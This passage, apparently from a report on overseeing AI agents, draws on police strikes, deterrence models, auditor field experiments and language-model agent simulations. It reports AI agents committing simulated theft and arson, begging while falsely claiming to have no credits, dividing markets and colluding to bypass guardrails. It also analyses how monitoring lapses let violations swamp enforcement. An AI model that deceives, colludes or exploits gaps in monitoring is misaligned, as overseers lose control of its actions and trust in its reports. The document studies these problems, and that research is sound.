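Much of this violence came from people already in conflict. Mancha matched people killed during the 2020 police strike in Fortaleza, Ceará's capital, against court records. In districts that two gangs were fighting over, suspected gang members accounted for about 70% of the extra deaths. Mancha argues that each gang expects fewer consequences for attacking when the police are away, and also fears that its rival will attack first. Killings rose less during a strike in 2011, before a truce between the country's two largest gangs broke down.

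### Argentina, 2013

In December 2013, police revolts over pay spread across most of Argentina. Police in Córdoba province stopped work on 3 December, and looters robbed more than 1,000 shops in the provincial capital. The governor raised basic police pay by 33%, and the disorder there ended. Police in other provinces then made similar demands. In ten days the revolts reached 21 of the country's 23 provinces, and most governors settled, some with raises of up to 45%. Unofficial counts put the dead at 18, and business groups reported that looters had hit 1,900 businesses. Neither figure comes with an estimate of the deaths or looting expected in an ordinary December.

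The revolts were partly a common-cause failure. Inflation of about 25% was eroding police pay everywhere, and Christmas was coming, so several forces might have revolted at about the same time without influencing one another. But the revolts spread after the police in Córdoba showed that a strike could win a large rise within a day or two, which suggests there was also a cascade. The governor's concession ended the strike there but made strikes elsewhere more likely.

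Espírito Santo's governor refused to concede, calling the strike blackmail. Police and their families threatened to strike in neighbouring Rio de Janeiro, and the state's own Civil Police threatened to join in, but no wave of strikes like Argentina's followed. Refusing meant enduring a strike that lasted 22 days. Two cases are too few to show that refusing stops strikes from spreading, but they do illustrate the tradeoff a principal faces: conceding may encourage more strikes, and refusing may prolong the current one.

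### Strikes and slowdowns without a crime wave

For five days in January 1971, around 20,000 New York police officers refused to report for regular duty. They said they would still respond to serious crimes and emergencies, but they stopped routine patrols. The department used senior officers and auxiliaries to deploy about 15% of its normal strength. No surge of crime or unrest followed.

The strike was mainly over pay, but the first day-shift officers to walk out came from a precinct where investigators had just issued subpoenas in a police corruption inquiry. As in Melbourne, scrutiny of the police helped set off the strike, although this time the city stayed calm.

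*Police Strikes and Conventional Crime* (Pfuhl, 1983) examined FBI records from 11 American cities. It found that strikes had no significant or systematic effect on reported burglary, robbery, larceny or car theft, regardless of the length of the strike or the size of the city.

Pfuhl's analysis is an important counterweight to the Brazilian studies, but it may miss real effects. Cardoso and Resende object that it is purely descriptive and does not control for other influences on crime. The FBI collects these records by the month, so dilution is a problem here too. If a three-day strike doubled burglaries, the month's total would rise by only about 10%. People may also report fewer crimes when no officer is there to take the report. Pfuhl did not study killings, which are less likely to go unrecorded and which rose most clearly in Brazil.

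In late 2014 and early 2015, New York's police almost stopped proactive policing, the practice of seeking out minor offences before anybody complains. The slowdown followed protests over the death of Eric Garner, whom an officer had put in a chokehold. *Evidence that curtailing proactive policing can reduce major crime* (Sullivan and O'Keeffe, 2017) analysed several years of police data and found that civilian complaints of major crimes, such as burglary and felony assault, fell during the slowdown and shortly after it. *Study suggests proactive policing may do more harm than good* (2017), a news summary of the research, puts the fall at 3% to 6% over about seven weeks.

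Sullivan and O'Keeffe infer that aggressive enforcement of minor laws provokes more serious crime, perhaps because it angers the people who live under it. But Sullivan told PsyPost, in *Aggressive policing tactics actually make crime worse, study suggests*, that the study had not identified the mechanism, although it had ruled out a fall in reporting as the explanation. The police had not stopped enforcing the law entirely, and people who called them about a burglary could still expect a response.

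Evidence from slowdowns elsewhere in the United States is mixed. Aziani's review includes studies that link reduced police activity to more shootings in Baltimore and Chicago. But in Missouri, police made fewer stops after 2014 without any noticeable effect on crime. Officers found something in a larger share of those stops, so they may have cut mainly the least useful stops.

### What separates the two groups

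The number of officers who stop work does not by itself explain the difference. The table lists some of the cases in order of how much policing disappeared.

| Case | Loss of police presence | Reported effect on crime |
|---|---|---|
| New York 2014–15 | little, but officers largely ignored minor offences | complaints of major crime down 3–6% |
| Bahia 2012 | 33–50% | murders up 78% |
| Melbourne 1923 | about half | riots and looting |
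| Ceará 2020 | about half, allowing for troops | killings up 110–250% |
| Ceará 2011–12 | 70–90% | murders up 124% |
| New York 1971 | about 85% | no surge |
| Cleveland 1978 | nearly all | no immediate effect |

In Guerra's comparison within Brazil, the larger police withdrawal had the larger effect. That pattern does not hold across countries. Melbourne had riots in 1923, but New York had none in 1971, when it lost far more of its police.

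Emergency response probably explains some of this. Bachett and Caruso note that partial strikes tend to do less harm, especially when officers still answer emergency calls, as they promised to do in New York in 1971. Cleveland doesn't fit this explanation well, because its strike left only a handful of senior officers to guard the city. But the report that the strike had no immediate effect appeared the day after the walkout. Reports that San Francisco had stayed calm when most of its officers struck in 1975 appeared about two days into the strike. Journalists writing that early would have missed most of the trouble in Melbourne and Espírito Santo.

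Publicity matters because people can exploit an absence of police only if they know about it. But it cannot be enough, since New Yorkers knew about the 1971 strike too. Existing conflicts seem to matter more. Fortaleza had rival gangs, Montreal had angry taxi drivers, and Mancha cites research that class tension added to the violence in Boston. *The Memphis police strike* (Giacopassi and Sparger, 1981) likewise argues that understanding such a strike requires looking at the conditions that preceded it.

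The value of substitutes is harder to judge because governments usually send troops after the disorder has begun, so a simple comparison would make troops appear to cause crime. In Brazil, killings rose on average even though the army or the National Guard usually stood in for the police. Soldiers may be poor replacements for officers who know the district, or they may have arrived too late. In New York in 1971, the replacements were mostly senior officers, who already knew the work.

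The length of a police stoppage seems to affect how long the harm lasts more than whether it starts. Order broke down in Montreal within hours, while New York's slowdown went on for weeks without a rise in major crime. In Mancha's data, killings stayed high for longer in strikes of more than 11 days. Even a modest loss of police may do harm if it lasts. Mancha cites a study of Newark, New Jersey, where crime rose compared with neighbouring Jersey City after Newark laid off 13% of its officers in 2010.

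The most likely explanation is that order breaks down only when people come to believe that nobody will respond and some of them already want to do what the police had been preventing. This fits most of the cases, but there are few of them and their features overlap. The Brazilian strikes, for example, combined long police absences with armed gangs and high murder rates.

### Why AI agents may respond differently

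Even in the worst of these cases, most people did not loot or kill anyone. Habit must have restrained many of them, as must knowing that the police would return and that their neighbours would remember what they did. An AI agent has no neighbours to remember what it did, and it may carry no reputation from one task to the next. Training can give it something like habits, but police strikes are not evidence of how well it would keep to them when nobody is checking.

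People in a city also differ in how they respond when the police leave. Some will break a window right away, some will join in only once others have started, as in threshold models of crowds, and many never will. Agents that run on the same model may be much more alike, so during a lapse in monitoring nearly all of them may either keep to the rules or break them. If they break them, the violations could outgrow what the remaining monitors can punish, which is known as enforcement swamping.

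A police strike is also widely reported, whereas a distracted or defecting AI monitor gives no notice that it has stopped doing its job. AI workers that don't know about the lapse can't take advantage of it, but if they share a log or message channel, they could all find out within seconds. The principal would then not have the two days to respond that the authorities had in Melbourne and Espírito Santo.

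The famous police strikes are a biased sample, even for predicting how people behave. Writers often cite Boston and Montreal because those cities had riots, while strikes that passed quietly are easily forgotten. Mancha's average increase of 45% is a better guide to a typical strike than the 43 killings in one day in Espírito Santo, but even that average comes from Brazil, which has one of the world's highest murder rates.

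The Melbourne police strike does not show that AI monitors would rebel against being monitored, either. The constables resented having colleagues spy on them, but they also had complaints about their pay and pensions. An AI monitor receives neither, and whether it resists being checked will depend on how its developers trained it.

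## Simulations of deterrence when enforcement is weak

In a simulation, a researcher can find out where order breaks down by changing how many violators the monitor is able to punish and keeping everything else the same. No government can do this with a real police strike by rerunning it with a few more officers on duty. However, the researcher must also decide how the simulated violators behave. In the newest simulations, language models make those choices instead, but their choices may depend on the prompt's wording.

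### How violations swamp a fixed capacity to punish

The usual account of deterrence multiplies the probability of punishment by its severity. A worker with a 20% chance of losing 5 expects to lose 1, so a violation that gains more than 1 is worth the risk. Deterrence depends on the probability the worker perceives. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, notes that people who have been punished revise their estimate of the risk and act on the new estimate.

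If a monitor can punish only a limited number of violators, the probability that any one of them is punished also depends on how many others break the rules. Each extra violation lowers the risk for everyone else, an effect called enforcement swamping. *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (Kleiman and Kilmer, 2009) models its consequences.

In a small example, ten workers share a monitor that sees every violation but can punish only one worker per round, picked at random from the violators. Each violation adds 1 to a worker's payoff, and each punishment subtracts 3.

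| Violators | Chance of punishment for each | Expected loss | Gain minus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3 | −2 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 33% | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.3 | +0.7 |

The group has two stable states, one in which nobody violates and one in which all ten workers do. A worker that violates alone is certain to lose 3, so nobody starts. When all ten violate, each expects to lose only 0.3, so nobody stops. The tipping point is three violators, where each breaks even. A fourth worker would gain slightly by joining them, so a group with three violators is more likely to grow to ten than to fall back to none.

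The lasting damage from a lapse in monitoring depends on how many workers exploit it. Suppose all ten workers comply, and the monitor spends one round on other work. The workers find out, and all of them violate because nobody will be punished. In the next round the monitor returns and, as before, can punish one worker. If each worker expects the other nine to keep violating, it expects to lose 0.3 and gain 1 by violating again, so it does. The monitor then punishes one worker every round without restoring compliance. If only two workers had noticed the lapse, each would have expected to lose 1.5 in the next round, more than the gain of 1, and both would have stopped.

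Restoring compliance takes more punishments than the monitor can normally carry out. Two punishments in a round bring the expected loss for each of the ten violators to 0.6, and three bring it to 0.9, which is still too little to deter them. Four bring it to 1.2, which is enough. If the workers know that four punishments are coming, they stop violating, and after that the threat of a single punishment is enough again. Melbourne's government did something similar in 1923 when it replaced striking police with a much larger number of special constables.

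More enforcement can therefore lead to less punishment. In *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, Kleiman (2009) lists this among the results that follow from fairly minimal assumptions about behaviour. Another is that a temporary increase in enforcement capacity can have a lasting effect. In Kleiman's example, the same teacher with the same children may end up with a well-behaved class or an unruly one because of chance events early in the year.

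Acting early also requires fewer punishments. If the monitor in the example responds when only four workers are violating, two punishments in one round are enough. Kulick, Prieger and Kleiman (2016) similarly conclude in *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* that when another policy makes smuggling more profitable, enforcement achieves more before the illegal market has grown than afterwards.

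Harsher penalties deter violations here, unlike in Tsebelis's inspection game, because the monitor does not respond by checking less. Doubling the penalty to 6 moves the tipping point from three violators to six. The tipping point equals the number of punishments available multiplied by the ratio of the penalty to the gain from violating. If it exceeds the number of workers, the high-violation state disappears.

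The same formula implies that a monitor that can only block actions deters no violations. A blocked worker loses only what it would have gained, so the penalty equals the gain and the tipping point is at one violator. Even a lone worker that is certain to be blocked breaks even by trying. The monitor still prevents the violations it has time to stop, but deterrence would need some further consequence that the worker behaves as though it wants to avoid, such as losing the chance to finish its task.

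In Joshua Epstein's 2002 model of civil violence, swamping happens locally. Simulated citizens and police move around a grid, and a citizen rebels when its grievance exceeds its expected penalty for rebelling by more than a fixed threshold. It estimates its risk of arrest from the ratio of police to active rebels it can see, so a few rebels who happen to gather make rebellion safer for their neighbours. Long calm periods end in sudden outbursts. When Epstein withdrew police gradually, calm lasted for some time before a small further reduction set off a rebellion. The violation rate would therefore give little warning of a slow decline in monitoring.

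Tipping points also occur in models without any limit on punishment. *Modeling the Underlying Dynamics of the Spread of Crime* finds a threshold between a low-crime and a high-crime state that resembles the reproduction number of a disease. Tipping points are easy to produce in a model, but this does not establish that a given group of workers has one. If the ten workers differed a lot in how tempted they were, the number breaking the rules might be able to settle at several levels between none and ten.

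### Punishing in an announced order

When the capacity to punish is small, punishing violators at random leaves each one's risk too low to deter anyone. Kleiman and Kilmer recommend concentrating punishment on a few violators at a time and shifting it to others as those comply.

In the example, the principal numbers the workers from one to ten and announces that the monitor will punish only the lowest-numbered violator in each round. Worker 1 is now certain to lose 3 if it violates, whatever the others do, so it complies. Worker 2 predicts this and complies too, because it would be the lowest-numbered violator. The same reasoning applies to each worker in turn, so all ten comply and the monitor never punishes anyone.

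Workers that cannot reason this far can still learn from punishment. Worker 1 is punished in the first round and stops violating, worker 2 does the same in the second, and after ten rounds and ten punishments all ten workers comply. Random enforcement would also have inflicted ten punishments by then, but all ten workers would still be violating.

The announced order also helps the system recover after the monitor is distracted. Worker 1 again faces certain punishment for a violation as soon as the monitor returns, so the high-violation state no longer sustains itself. The principal needs four times its normal capacity to recover with random enforcement, but only its normal capacity with an announced order.

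The principal could rank types of violation instead of workers. A company might announce that its monitor will always act on the publication of customers' data before any other violation. Kleiman's *When Brute Force Fails*, a report to the US Justice Department, stresses that authorities must say precisely what they will not tolerate. It adds that people worry too much about the immediate future relative to the distant one, which helps explain why swift and certain punishment matters more than severe punishment. There is a little evidence that announcements alone have an effect. *Insurance Fraud in Korea, Its Seriousness, and Policy Implications* cites research in which a written reminder of the possible sanctions influenced policyholders' behavior.

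An announced order treats workers openly unequally, and those near the end of the list can violate freely until their turn comes. It also assumes that each worker acts in its own interest, which may not be true of workers that cooperate. AI workers also may not remember earlier punishments. If an agent starts each task afresh, the principal would have to include the announcement in its instructions or training.

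### Punishing those who fail to punish

The monitor in Kleiman and Kilmer's model is willing to punish violators but overstretched. In political scientist Robert Axelrod's simulations, anyone may punish a violator, but the punisher loses something by doing so and gets no direct benefit.

In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*, Axelrod (1986) simulates 20 players, each with two traits. Boldness is the highest chance of being seen at which a player will still violate the norm, and vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a violation it sees. A violation gives the violator 3 points and takes 1 from every other player. A punishment takes 9 points from the violator and 2 from the punisher. Each player gets four opportunities to violate the norm. The more successful players then have more offspring, who inherit their traits with occasional random changes and play as the next generation.

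The score of one player, whom Axelrod calls Lee, shows how punishing others puts a player at a disadvantage. Lee gained 3 points from its only violation and lost 9 when another player punished it. It lost 36 more from the other players' 36 violations and 18 from punishing nine of them, so it finished with −60. An identical player that punished no one would have finished with −42 and left more offspring.

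Axelrod ran this game five times for 100 generations each. One run ended with a partly established norm against violations, two ended with little boldness and little vengefulness, and two ended with a great deal of boldness and almost no vengefulness. These three outcomes turned out to be stages of one process. At first, players are vengeful enough that bold players do badly, so boldness falls. Then vengefulness falls, because players who punish do worse than those who don't, and eventually players can be bold with impunity.

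Axelrod's solution was a *metanorm*, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish. A player who sees a violation and ignores it now risks losing 9 points if another player notices. This resembles Hurwicz's circle of guards, except that all 20 players guard one another. The norm took hold in all five runs, provided the population began with enough vengefulness.

*Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (Galan and Izquierdo, 2005) reports 1,000 runs of each of Axelrod's two games, lasting up to a million generations. After 100 generations, the metanorm had nearly always succeeded, as Axelrod had reported, but in the long run it usually collapsed, whatever the starting conditions.

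The metanorm tends to fail because it deters so many violations. When boldness is very low, players commit only violations that hardly anybody can see. A player who ignores one of these is unlikely to be noticed either, so leniency goes unpunished and spreads. Vengefulness can also drift downwards by chance while there is nothing to punish. When somebody later commits a more visible violation, too few players may be willing to punish it.

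This explains the odd result that the norm survived in almost every run when Galan and Izquierdo raised the reward for violating from 3 to 10. The higher reward led to more violations, which created more chances to catch players who ignored violations. In a group of workers that rarely misbehaves, Rahman's planted violations might have the same effect more efficiently, by giving monitors something to report and whoever checks the monitors something to look for.

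Other changes made the collapse quicker. Under the original payoffs, which are extreme, a player can gain at most 3 in one round by violating the norm but could in principle lose 3,078 for failing to punish others. Dividing the losses from these second-order punishments by ten, for both the punisher and the punished, was enough to make the norm collapse quickly. The norm also collapsed quickly under a different but equally reasonable rule for choosing which players reproduce. It is unclear how long a million generations would be in real time, so the long-run result may matter little to a company that replaces its models every few months. The sensitivity to payoffs is more worrying, because nobody knows what the right payoffs would be for AI monitors.

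Both versions also assume that a player punishes lenient monitors exactly as readily as it punishes violators. Without a strong link between the two kinds of punishment, players that obey the norm but leave enforcement to others would do best. A developer that builds all its monitors from one model may get something like this link, since a model that is reluctant to report workers is presumably also reluctant to report lenient monitors. But then one flaw in the model would weaken both kinds of enforcement.

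### When better detection only adds to the workload

*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, models a violator that adapts. A regulator commits to a detection technology, and a firm decides whether to do something harmful. If the regulator detects and punishes the violation, the firm can pay to redesign it, and the regulator then has to detect the new version.

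Because sanctions are limited, the game has three equilibria. In *full compliance*, the firm never breaks the rules. In *harm until recognition*, it breaks them until the regulator catches it and then stops. In *persistent redesign*, it keeps producing new versions.

An invented example illustrates when each occurs. Suppose a violation earns the firm 1 a month until the regulator detects it, the fine is 2 and a redesign costs 3. If the chance of detection is 5% a month, each version lasts 20 months on average. A redesigned version then earns 20 and costs 5, including the fine, so the firm keeps redesigning. If the regulator doubles the chance of detection to 10%, a version lasts 10 months on average and still earns more than it costs. The regulator has twice as many cases, but the public suffers as much harm as before. The firm stops redesigning only if the chance of detection exceeds 20%,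 and it avoids the first violation, which needs no redesign, only if the chance exceeds 50%.

Jin and colleagues conclude that partial investment in AI monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterrence. The required chance of detection also rises if the firm can use AI to make redesigns cheaper. In the example, cutting the cost of a redesign from 3 to 1 would raise it from 20% to 33%.

Congestion gets worse when people have to confirm what the AI flags. With 100 such firms, a system might correctly flag ten each month but also raise 30 false alarms. If the staff can review only 20 of the 40 cases, they will confirm about five of the ten real ones, and the effective chance of detection falls from 10% to 5%. With only ten false alarms, they could review every case and confirm all ten violations, without the system detecting any more of them. Jin and colleagues find that the precision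 of the AI's flags matters as much as how intensively it monitors.

As in the ten-worker example, half measures can make things worse. A temporary burst of punishment can move the ten workers permanently to the better state, but the firm would start redesigning again as soon as the chance of detection fell below the threshold, so the regulator has to keep it above that level.

AI workers may be closer to persistent redesign than firms are, because trying again takes them so little effort. Retrying can be harmless, as when Codex looked for a safer approach after a refusal. But if a worker's aim itself breaks the rules and retrying is easy, the monitor must catch a very large share of the retries before the worker does better by giving up.

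### Societies of language-model agents

All the models so far assume how agents respond to risk. Kleiman and Kilmer's violators respond to the odds of punishment, Axelrod's players inherit strategies that have succeeded, and Jin and colleagues' firm calculates its best response. These models can show what would happen if AI agents behaved in these ways, but not whether they do. Simulations with language models let researchers observe the response instead of assuming it. They also cost much more to run, so researchers run fewer of them, and changing the prompt or model can change the result.

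In 2026 the company Emergence AI set up five simulated towns with ten agents each. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 40 locations and over 120 tools, or commands for actions such as moving, sending messages and voting. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth ran on a mixture of all four. The agents had different jobs, such as scientist or conflict mediator, and had to earn energy to stay alive. The rules banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. Agents could file complaints at a police station, but enforcement was up to the agents, who could punish or even remove one another if 70% of the voters agreed.

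After 15 days the towns looked very different. The crime counts, which cover punches, thefts and arson, come from Emergence AI's own report, *EMERGENCE WORLD*.

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about 4 days | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 |

Akkil and colleagues count 237 crimes in the mixed town, not 352, and neither document explains the difference. They ran each set-up several times and found the overall pattern consistent, but report figures from only one run of each. They also chose cheaper models over the companies' flagships, and newer models have since replaced them.

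Emergence AI argues that societies of agents hit tipping points instead of declining gradually, so monitoring and then intervening may be too slow. The data only weakly support this. Crimes in the Gemini town rose in a nearly straight line over all 15 days. The Grok town had about as many crimes per day, roughly 46, yet it collapsed within four days, while every agent in the Gemini town survived. The GPT-5-mini town died out because its agents neglected to earn energy, not because of crime.

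A second claim is that agents pick up bad behaviour from their neighbours. Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town. In the mixed town, Akkil and colleagues report only three crimes in 8,168 actions, all by one of the two Claude agents. Grok's behaviour changed much more, and in the opposite direction. Its crimes fell from 4.6% of actions among other Grok agents to 0.4% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues think the more law-abiding majority restrained it. If so, an agent's neighbours can reduce violations as well as increase them, but one published run is not enough to rule out chance.

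These results don't measure the effect of weak enforcement, because all five towns had the same means of enforcement. The set-up may also have encouraged crime by giving agents ready-made commands for arson and theft, along with an instruction not to use them.

The study is more informative about detection. Akkil and colleagues had a language model search every logged action for deception, then checked its flags against the simulation's records. In the mixed town, they confirmed 12 of 28 flags, found seven to be wrong, and could not verify the other nine. Some of the wrong flags accused agents of lying when they had truthfully reported a theft or arson. A monitor that makes such mistakes would waste reviewers' time, as in Jin and colleagues' model, and discourage other agents from reporting crimes. The orderly Claude town had the most confirmed deception, which a count of crimes alone would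 have missed. Almost all of its 18 cases involved agents that begged for credits while claiming to have none.

Emergence AI has since run eight more simulations of how leading models handle cybersecurity threats. Angelo (2026), in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*, reports that the agents easily teamed up to get around their restrictions. Such cooperation could undermine an announced order of punishment, which depends on each worker fearing for itself.

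### Enforced rules in simulated markets

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) did vary enforcement in *Institutional AI*. In their simulation, two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly decide how much of two goods to produce. Prices fall as the firms' total output rises, so the firms can profit by dividing the market, each concentrating on one good. Earlier research had shown that language models learn to divide the market without being told to, even when they cannot communicate with each other.

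The simulation used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each paired with itself and with the others. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran it 90 times under each of three conditions:

- With no rules, 50% of runs ended in severe collusion.
- With a written ban on collusion in the firms' prompts but no penalties, 44.4% did.
- With an automatic system of warnings, fines and suspensions, 5.6% did.

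The unenforced written ban made little difference on average, and two firms that both ran on GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it. Agents in the Claude town, however, followed the rules on theft and violence and committed no crimes. The two studies used different models, and language models may treat dividing a market as less wrong than arson, so these results don't show that written rules never work on AI agents.

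The fines were heavy, starting at 35% of a firm's profit for the round and rising to 100%. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues designed them on the principle that the probability of a sanction multiplied by its size should be at least as large as the profit from colluding. The system still issued 427 fines across the 90 runs, and only nine runs passed without any enforcement action, so the penalties fell short of the ideal in which the threat alone is enough.

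Two features of the design may make the enforcement system look more effective than it was. First, the system detected collusion by the same signs, concentration and specialisation, that the researchers later used to measure success. Firms that learned to stay just below its thresholds would therefore have counted as less collusive, a risk that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge. Second, the firms under enforcement received a notice every round about their status and how to improve it, while the firms under the written ban saw only a fixed text, so some of the improvement may have come from the notices rather than the fines.

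The enforcer was a fixed program that applied set thresholds without using a language model, so it had no goals of its own and could not become sympathetic to a firm or accept its excuses. Violations could not overwhelm it either, because there were only two firms and it could always fine both. The result is good evidence that reliable enforcement changes what language models do, but it doesn't show how they behave when enforcement is unreliable.

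### Enforcement at the agents' own expense

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies players who pay for enforcement themselves. Seven copies of a language model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each receives 20 tokens per round and decides how many to put into a common pool, which grows by 60% before the players share it equally. If all seven are in the same group, a player gets back only about 0.23 tokens for each token contributed. Each player therefore earns the most by contributing nothing, although the group earns the most when everyone contributes everything.

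In each round, the players also choose between a group that allows sanctions and one that does not. A member of the sanctioning group can spend a token to give another member one token or to take three away. Players keep their unspent tokens, so each has an incentive to leave enforcement to the others, as in Axelrod's game. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran most models five times, but ran two expensive ones only once.

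Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 that people contributed in an earlier experiment with the same basic design. It chose the sanctioning group almost every time. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, contributed only 5.4 and usually avoided the sanctioning group. In one round, it explained that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff".

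Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models tend to become free-riders, but their results are more mixed. The reasoning model o3-mini, on its medium setting, always joined the sanctioning group and always contributed enough that they did not class it as a free-rider. The only two models with a single run each are both reasoning models, which further weakens the comparison. The main pattern held when the researchers changed the payoffs and reworded the prompt, but they tried this only on Llama and o1-mini. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the finding may not hold for current ones, nearly all of which reason at length.

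The difference from human players is probably a better guide to how AI monitors might behave. People punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, whereas every language model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o almost never punished. Rewards kept cooperation going in these small groups, but supervising many workers this way would take a lot of resources, because rewards use more as compliance spreads, while a threat of punishment uses none when everybody complies. A monitor that avoids punishing would also be poor at deterring a worker that gains more from a violation than the monitor can offer for good behaviour.

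Of the enforcers in the three studies, these players come closest to having goals of their own. Each had something to lose by enforcing, but the prompts deliberately gave it no goal, so any selfishness or public spirit came from the model. The agents in Emergence AI's towns also had their own jobs and survival to consider when they voted on punishments. But in both cases the enforcers were ordinary members of the group. No principal had appointed them to watch the others, and none had to choose between reporting a violation honestly and pursuing a competing aim.

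## Field experiments and case evidence on human auditors and informers

An auditor faces that choice whenever the firm under inspection also pays for the audit, because the auditor may lose its next contract if it reports honestly. Economists have run experiments in factories and villages to test the effects of removing this conflict or checking more often.

### Factory auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily must send the state regulator an annual environmental audit. Each factory hires and pays its own auditor, which measures pollution in the wastewater and boiler smoke on three visits a year. To discourage false reporting, the regulator can ban auditors that file false reports, and no audit firm may inspect the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that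 would typically have cost around 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors were probably making up their readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. About half kept the old system. For the others, the experiment changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
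- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges came back unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat ones. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

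The engineers also repeated readings at some factories under the old system, where the auditors did not expect these checks. The auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings.

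Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they too reported more pollution at the factories under the new system. The improvement therefore came mainly from the new system rather than from better auditors signing up for it.

Factories also polluted less under the new system. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for factories far above the limit, so these had the most to fear from an honest report. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few control factories had extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11.

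The first three changes were introduced together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that they depend on one another. A better-paid auditor could still lie if nobody repeated its readings. Repeat readings alone would do little while factories chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still win business. The effect of pay for accuracy is a little easier to isolate, since it started a year later. Reported pollution at the reformed factories had been falling, but it rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. This suggests that the bonuses helped, though a separate randomised test would have given stronger evidence.

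### Village roads in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, raised the chance of an audit without changing the auditors' incentives. The experiment covered 608 villages on Java that were about to surface a dirt road with a government grant, typically of about $8,800. Such projects normally had a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken randomly chose 283 villages and told them, before building started, that an audit was certain. Prosecutions were rare, so the main threat was that the auditors would read out their findings at a public meeting.

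To estimate how much money had gone missing, engineers dug samples from the finished roads, surveyed local prices and asked villagers what the project had paid them. They then compared the likely cost with the village's accounts. On average, 24% of the reported spending was missing. Making an audit certain reduced the missing share by about eight percentage points.

The audits helped, though this was not obvious beforehand, because village officials might just have shared the money with corrupt auditors. Even when an audit was certain, almost 20% of the spending remained unaccounted for. Olken suggests that this may be because the auditors mostly found procedural faults and seldom found proof of theft. Officials in the audited villages also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, so some of the corruption may have changed form.

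Olken also tried getting villagers to do the monitoring. Some villages received hundreds of invitations to the meetings at which officials account for the money, and some of these also received anonymous comment forms. The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, but neither measure significantly reduced the total amount missing. Invitations reduced theft from wages, probably because workers had a personal interest in checking their pay, but had no effect on theft from materials, which made up about three quarters of spending. The comment forms helped only when schools handed them out, because village officials could give them mainly to their supporters when they controlled the distribution.

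The average effect of villagers' involvement may hide an interaction with audits. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, build on Olken's experiment and find that involving villagers greatly reduced missing spending where no audit was due, but had no effect where one was. They argue that people put less effort into monitoring when they believe a credible auditor will do it.

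### Rewarding the first to confess

An informer already has the evidence that an outside auditor would have to find. Competition authorities use informers against cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up a market. Under a leniency programme, the first member to confess and hand over evidence escapes punishment. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a cartel of truck makers that the European Commission fined €2.93 billion in 2016. MAN, the member that revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion.

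Suppose two firms each expect to earn another 30 from their cartel. The authority has a 10% chance of catching them without a confession, and the fine is 100 each. If both keep quiet, each expects 30 − 10 = 20. A firm that confesses alone pays nothing but ends the cartel, so it gets 0, while its partner loses 100. If both confess, only the first avoids the fine, so each has an even chance of paying 100 and expects to lose 50.

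A firm that trusts its partner stays quiet, because staying quiet earns 20 and confessing earns 0. But if it thinks its partner is more than about 29% likely to confess, it should confess too. If the authority's chance of catching them rises to 25%, that threshold drops to 9%. If the chance of being caught is above 30%, staying quiet loses money even with a loyal partner, so both firms race to confess.

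Leniency can thus work through fear of the authority or fear of one's partner. Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues found in a laboratory experiment (*Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*) that leniency deterred cartels mainly through distrust between partners, and that high fines deterred cartels even when the authority had no chance of finding them unaided. The US Justice Department puts more weight on fear of the authority. In *Deputy Assistant Attorney General Richard Powers Delivers Remarks*, Powers lists a heightened fear of detection among the three things every effective programme needs, along with severe sanctions and predictable enforcement.

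Researchers cannot count the cartels that stay hidden, so they have to infer from the ones authorities find whether leniency reduces the total number. If a leniency programme works, discoveries should rise at first as members confess, then fall because fewer cartels are left. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, Miller (2009) examined every US cartel indictment over 20 years and found a pattern consistent with both better detection and stronger deterrence. But discoveries would also fall if the remaining cartels became better at hiding, so this interpretation depends partly on Miller's model of how cartels behave.

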